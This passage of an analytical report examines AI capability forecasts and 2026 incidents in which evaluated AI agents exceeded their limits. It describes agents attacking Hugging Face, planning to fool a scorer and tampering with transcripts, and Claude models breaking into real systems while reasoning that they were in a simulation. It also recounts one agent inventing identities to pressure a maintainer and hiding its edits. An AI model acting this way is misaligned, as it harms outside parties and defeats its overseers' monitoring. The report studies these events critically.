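Some of the gap comes from the human timings. METR times programmers with general skills, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A week-long METR task could then take someone who knows the field half a day. A tenfold difference in speed would explain most of the gap at a 50% success rate, but not a factor of 33 or 41 at 80%.

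AI's ability also varies greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time when they monitor training runs, but 25% of the time when they write code for the systems that serve finished models to users. AI still can't reliably do work that takes a junior programmer an afternoon. It has gone much further in mathematics. Paul Christiano argued in a lecture reported by the Canadian news site BetaKit that AI-driven advances in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. In late November, Zvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. If the proof stands, AI has helped to do something that no mathematician managed alone.

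### How fast they are improving

Shortly before the November update, METR's chart showed horizons doubling roughly every four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the update itself. At the faster rate, a horizon of one working week would take 20 months to grow about fiftyfold to one working year, which it would reach in the summer of 2028.

However, METR regards its longest horizon estimates as unreliable. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model completed nearly all of them, the results showed that it was good but could hardly show how good, and a single failure could change its rank. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She added that METR has few very long tasks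 and often guesses how long a person would need for them.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but the human completion times for those tasks are again estimates.

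These errors affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon 2.3 times too long makes a forecast only about four months too early. A wrong doubling time would affect the forecast far more. At METR's older estimate of seven months, going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon would take more than three years. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time, which could be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

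Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its independent estimate, the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian news site iXBT. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, horizons double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, which agrees with METR's estimate. This supports METR's estimate less than it seems to, because the rule is based on models that METR had measured.

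It is also unclear what a point on such an index means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can rank models but not show how much better one is than another. Points on a test, unlike degrees on a thermometer, may not be equal, so a ten-point gain may be trivial at one end of the scale and enormous at the other. Claims that progress has "doubled" depend on treating the points as equal.

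The trend may also be narrower than the averages suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers automatically, so companies can train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that pass. A computer can't check a choice of research direction this way, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

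OpenAI's figures for real work have also risen quickly. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. Naam requires an 80% success rate and finds much slower growth from June to October. These findings can both be true because agents now sometimes complete long tasks they used to fail, but still fail short ones too often for people to stop checking their work.

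One predicted slowdown has not happened so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power. Tenfold growth a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal gives for November.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasting would be fairly easy if this growth simply continued. The more alarming claim is that it will accelerate because AI systems increasingly do AI research. Until recently, almost all the evidence for this came from AI companies.

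In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every human working day. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to iXBT. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

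Hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress, because an agent that spends all night on a useless experiment adds to the total. To measure progress directly, METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

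The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff mostly use the models as research assistants, but the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's view that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon".

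In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. One would expect research as a whole to speed up by less than that, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

METR took no payment from Anthropic and reached its own conclusions, although it used free access to the models. But the data were Anthropic's, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. His worry is reasonable, but everyone else has to trust METR's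 account of the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

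There are other explanations for at least part of the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals after a slow start, as Naam argues. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi, however, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so anyone relying on public models would miss it.

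### A simple model of the feedback

A doubling of speed does not show that the speed will double again. Economists' models of research help to separate the two. Let A be the level of AI software, for instance how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

The left side is the speed at which the software improves. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is smaller, they partly duplicate one another's work.

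With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down whenever β is above zero. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that better software means proportionally more research effort. Replacing R with A gives:

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

The proportional growth rate is this divided by A, or A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and growth speeds up. Take a first doubling of four months:

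| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 3.5 months | 23 months |
| 0 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 4.6 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better by this measure. In the top row, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 31 months. Nothing real grows without limit, so the equation must stop describing the world before then. Even in the bottom row, the software improves a thousandfold in under seven years.

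Limited computing power can move a case from the top row to the bottom one. Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.6 and the supply of chips is fixed. If research depends equally on AI labour and computing power for experiments, R grows only with the square root of A. R^λ then grows as A^0.4 instead of A^0.8, and the balance changes from 0.2 to −0.2. This example is too pessimistic, because companies keep buying chips and better software gets more out of each one. But it shows why two people who agree about how clever AI systems will be at research can disagree completely about what happens next.

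Slow experiments limit how short the doubling time can get. In the top row, it falls from four months to two after five doublings. If every further doubling needs a two-month training run, the doubling time can't fall any lower, and growth would continue at a steady rate that is still 64-fold a year.

People can limit the pace of progress too. If AI did 80% of the work on a project instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old pace, the project would finish only five times as fast. Discussing its own data, OpenAI likewise says that as agents take over more tasks, the tasks they cannot do will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. At present these include judging which ideas are worth pursuing, the kind of work on which the models METR tested did badly.

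METR's result does not settle the value of λ − β, because a powerful new tool can double researchers' pace once without speeding them up again. Evidence of compounding would be a second and third speed-up as the models improve. METR has seen signs that some growth rates rose further recently, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints part of the assessment in German. METR also found no significant bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress within 12 months, but its staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times and are not confident in that conclusion.

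### How far the improvement could go

The last part of the claim is that the process ends in superintelligence. Trends are of limited help here because a time horizon measures AI by how long humans take to do a task, and there is no such time for tasks that no human can do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know what time horizon would correspond to even an automated programmer, or whether any finite one would. The case that AI will reach superintelligence therefore depends mostly on arguments, several of which critics dispute.

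Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, argues that there is no rational basis for concern because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than people. If anyone knew, they would have built it already. Her colleague Olle Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that the same argument could be used to dismiss every technology that does not exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hattiangadi's reasoning would justify Rutherford's dismissal and make the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons baseless.

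Häggström is right that her argument proves too much. She also overlooks how people build AI. The developers of the best Go programs could not have written down the moves that beat the world champion; the programs learned them through training. But Häggström's reply only removes a reason to be certain that superintelligence will not arrive. He gives no reason to expect it by 2030, and instead refers readers to the technical literature on recursive self-improvement.

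The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also borrows a parody argument from a 2017 paper, that machines can never be larger than people because size might mean height, weight or volume, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

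Alexander has the stronger argument about whether intelligence is a single quantity. Models that improve at translation do tend to improve at programming as well, and he points out that Pinker doubted earlier advances that then happened. But the common factor could partly reflect newer models having had more of every kind of training, and METR's results on judgement show how uneven abilities remain. Pinker's remark about experiments also holds. It corresponds to the floor in the model above, because a system that needs a two-year trial to learn whether a drug works must wait two years, however intelligent it is.

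### The dispute over "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against a sudden transformation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, quotes them at length in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

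"AI as Normal Technology" cites a review of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety reasons. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, for instance, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The paper also reports that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

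The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. More importantly, the group's forecast depends on AI companies adopting their own systems, which hospitals cannot delay.

The reply is right on this point, and OpenAI's later figures support it. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts could delay most of AI's effects on ordinary life for years, but it has little effect on whether a laboratory can build a superintelligence in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they write that their argument about slow effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

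They also expect limits on the methods themselves. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement needed careful testing on real roads, while a chess program could practise against itself for a few hours. Research fields can also get stuck on popular ideas, as AI did when it neglected neural networks. They expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project also expects no sudden jump, but says that growth can be gradual and still extremely fast. It adds that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars reflects how much data today's AI needs, and future systems may need far less. That is possible, but the group gives no evidence that it will happen within a few years.

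Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, rather than intelligence. For example, a brilliant adviser without money, staff or authority has less power than a mediocre minister. The AI Futures Project replies that comparisons of intelligence are meaningful at the extremes, giving the example that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This defends the word "superintelligence" but does not show how much power an extremely intelligent system would gain. The claim that AI will soon surpass humans could be true of every cognitive task even if AI still depended on people for electricity.

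### When forecasters expect it

Christiano gave one of the shortest forecasts in a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if development does not slow. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He told his audience in Toronto that progress must slow eventually, but that he sees no evidence that it will within four years.

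Other forecasts name different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development does not slow |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI researcher so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
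| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 | None given separately |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a company target) | Adequate safeguards |
| Concerned participants, 2023 study | AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Median of 2045 | None |
| Sceptics, 2023 study | The same | Median of 2450 | None |

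The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment. In August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change, so the group's new dates depend heavily on one study whose best evidence is secret. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

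Part of the spread in these forecasts comes from differing definitions. OpenAI could meet its target with a system that still takes instructions from people, which would fall well short of what Christiano describes. A system could replace every AI researcher and still be a poor negotiator or engineer, and reaching superintelligence from there depends on the feedback continuing. Displacing humans as the main force shaping the future takes even longer, because it requires power as well as ability. Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a government-imposed pause in 2027 would not prove them wrong.

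Differences in definition do not fully explain the disagreement over timing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects comprehensive human-level skill to take years or decades. That is a less demanding standard than Christiano's superintelligence, yet West expects it to be met later. They disagree about whether AI's success on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to work that a computer cannot check, and about how much limited computing power and slow experiments will hold back research once AI does most of it.

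## The claim that AI agents already slip their limits

The claim that AI agents already act outside the limits people set for them is easier to check than a forecast of superintelligence, because developers keep records of what their agents do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had attacked, or tried to attack, outside organisations during tests.

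All of these tests were cybersecurity evaluations, in which staff give an agent a hacking problem to find out how dangerous the model might be. The agent usually has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Testers often switch off the classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the commercial versions, so that they measure only the model.

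The word "escape" covers very different events. A dog that digs under a fence, a dog that walks through an open gate and a dog that bites someone on a walk have all misbehaved, but only the digging is evidence of how well the fence works. Useful questions about each incident are therefore whether there was a working barrier, whether the action went outside the agent's instructions, what the record shows about the agent's reasoning, how much the agent could do, and how people noticed and stopped it.

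The record of an agent's reasoning is mostly its chain of thought, the text the model writes between actions. When researchers write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are usually summarising this text, and the text can be misleading.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI restarted its runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. METR and the research group Redwood Research later sent three people to OpenAI to study what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging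 Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents faced a barrier: they had no direct internet access and installed software through a shared internal service. They left one another notes on this service and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. However, OpenAI already had reason to distrust the service. According to its technical report, agents had been leaving notes there since May, had used it to reach the internet by 26 May, and had taken administrator control of it in late June. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July and resumed testing the next day.

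Impossible tasks set off much of what followed. On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its assigned flaw could not yield the flag, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

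Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have had full marks on the first night.

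That search led to the attack. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped work on their own projects to join the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

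OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently, though on either account the agents wanted a passing score. OpenAI writes that they were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues at METR think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. METR's reading fits the sequence of events better, because agents that can already generate the answer have little reason to steal it.

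The attack violated the agents' instructions, which told them to use only the specified flaw. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. However, agents were also receiving assignments from other agents. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be persistent and to collaborate, so it may have treated these assignments as legitimate instructions.

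At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined also showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in making the transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In their reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. But a technique that deceives a scorer could also deceive a person reading the same log.

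METR thinks the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a long run. For example, one coordinating agent had others recruit agents that were running out of working time and press these recruits to try experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

The attack ended without deliberate action by OpenAI. Most of the coordinating agents shut down at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, by which time agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Staff connected this activity with the Hugging Face breach the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that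 OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

METR's account of the agents' reasoning is less reliable than its counts. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

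### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and Anthropic's fuller assessment in September adds a fourth. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environments connected to the internet. The agents therefore did not have to defeat a barrier in any of these cases, but the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access and was working in a simulation.

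It is harder to say whether Claude disobeyed. The prompts asked it to capture a flag and did not specify which systems were off limits. The more revealing evidence is how each model responded to signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In all four runs of this test it recognised that the company's systems were real, and in all four it carried on. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
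- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.
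- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it had been unable to abort its task.

The July report describes the techniques as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, so these cases are weaker evidence of ability than the attack on Hugging Face. They are stronger evidence of poor monitoring, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected anything, and Anthropic itself did not find the January incident until August.

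In July, Anthropic largely took the models' statements about being in a simulation at face value. For the September assessment, its researchers tested those statements by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript and editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. When the researchers showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding hours of work, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

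This is good evidence of what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic also found recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. The internal model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring after the restarts, because it carried on with the attack in most of them and the good outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better to a different kind of evidence, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

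### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

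In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

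AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI's evidence is mixed on whether the agents believed the people they were deceiving were real.

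On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff shut down every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so the alarm came from general security monitoring.

Anthropic's September assessment is also limited because it leaves out AISI's runs. Anthropic wrote that in its four incidents Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 disguised what it had done, and an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

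### Security failures and alignment failures

A security failure is a breakdown in the barriers and monitoring that should contain software no matter what it does. An alignment failure occurs when a model doesn't act as people intend. One event can involve both, but a company should fix them differently. Better isolation would prevent agents from reaching outside systems, while better training would make them less likely to attack the systems they can reach.

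Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits has considerable evidence for his view that these are generally security incidents. Anthropic still thinks its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The advisory firm IANS reads the OpenAI case similarly in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), emphasising gaps in monitoring and missed warnings.

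Anthropic at first took a position close to Dinaburg's. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. It argued that the models had reached the internet by an open path after being told in the prompt that there was none, and that its most recent model had stopped when it recognised that a target was real. The September experiments undermined much of this argument. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

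An agent's behavior also depends on the model, not on security alone. Anthropic built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Given the same opportunity, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

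OpenAI has evidence linking the behaviour to reinforcement learning, during which its models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no control for this. The agent gave itself full administrator rights on the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. Probing of this kind became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat during that run, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

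This makes it difficult to treat the attack as only a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

Poor instructions are another possible explanation, and they could count as either kind of failure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the harness and system prompt from its products, which encourages them to stay within bounds. Anthropic thinks its models might never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But the ExploitGym agents had a clear limit on their methods and put enormous effort into getting round it. Clearer instructions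 would probably have helped most in the Anthropic and AISI tests, where the prompts didn't state the limits.

Out-Law also mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That seems unlikely given how the incidents came to light. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and the attack on the open-source project was found by a government institute, which had no product to promote.

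### How to read the counts

AISI's figure looks like the most useful one, because it has both a number of cases and a number of runs. Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%, which is the 95% confidence interval. Splitting the runs by model gives a different picture:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
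|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5 to 14% |

The overall rate depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave to Mythos 5. It would have been about 1% without that model and about 21% for that model alone. The zero rate for the other five models is also uncertain, because 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 8%.

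The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals show, because they assume that the runs were independent, and some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. The 19 actions are even less independent of one another, since most of them came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The same caution applies to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of them joined after one agent had found a way in and another had posted it on the board, so the attack resembles one event with 700 participants more than 700 separate decisions to attack. OpenAI also withheld the exact number of agents it launched. The share that joined the attack would be 3.5% if it launched 20,000 and 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Among agents already established on the board, over 90% joined. The lower figures estimate how often an agent given such a test ends up in an attack, while the 90% figure shows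 how often agents join once others around them are attacking.

Anthropic's rate of break-ins depends heavily on which runs are counted. In its July review, the company found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious as its four known incidents. Those incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million. Neither figure measures how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it can, because most of those transcripts gave it no chance to. The 80% result for Mythos 5 comes closer to measuring this, but only for a simulated task that the model could not solve within the rules.

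The testers had asked the models to hack, switched off the classifiers and sometimes set impossible tasks, so none of these results gives a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Ordinary rates are probably much lower, although AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Even a rate of one in a million would mean about one incident a day if a company's agents carried out a million tasks daily.

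### What the companies disclosed

Much of this evidence comes from organisations investigating themselves, or from outsiders working under terms the companies had agreed to. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out most of the early signs in May and June and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks an independent investigation should answer both questions, The Decoder reports.

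OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

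Anthropic had similar power over a METR review of its internal report on misalignment risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that the company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. They based their review solely on the risk report. Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access to investigate the hacking incidents, including transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. The Indian Express notes that this investigation is separate from METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed.

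Disclosure can also make the most open organisations look the worst. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, and it found the fourth only while gathering transcripts for METR. A company that reports no incidents may have safer models, or it may not have searched. Even a thorough search can miss cases. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but they failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

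## Whether today's failures are evidence of a future loss of control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He gave the example of OpenAI, whose agents had taken over much of the company's computing infrastructure that summer. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*, which reports the speech, also gives a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

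In warnings of extinction, "loss of control" means an AI takeover, which is far larger than today's failures. In the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said that anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems in charge after a takeover would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The July failure was of a different kind, because OpenAI mostly didn't notice what its agents were doing, whereas people would notice a takeover but be unable to do anything about it. Anyone who treats the July failure as evidence of a future takeover therefore needs to argue for the connection.

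### Christiano's argument

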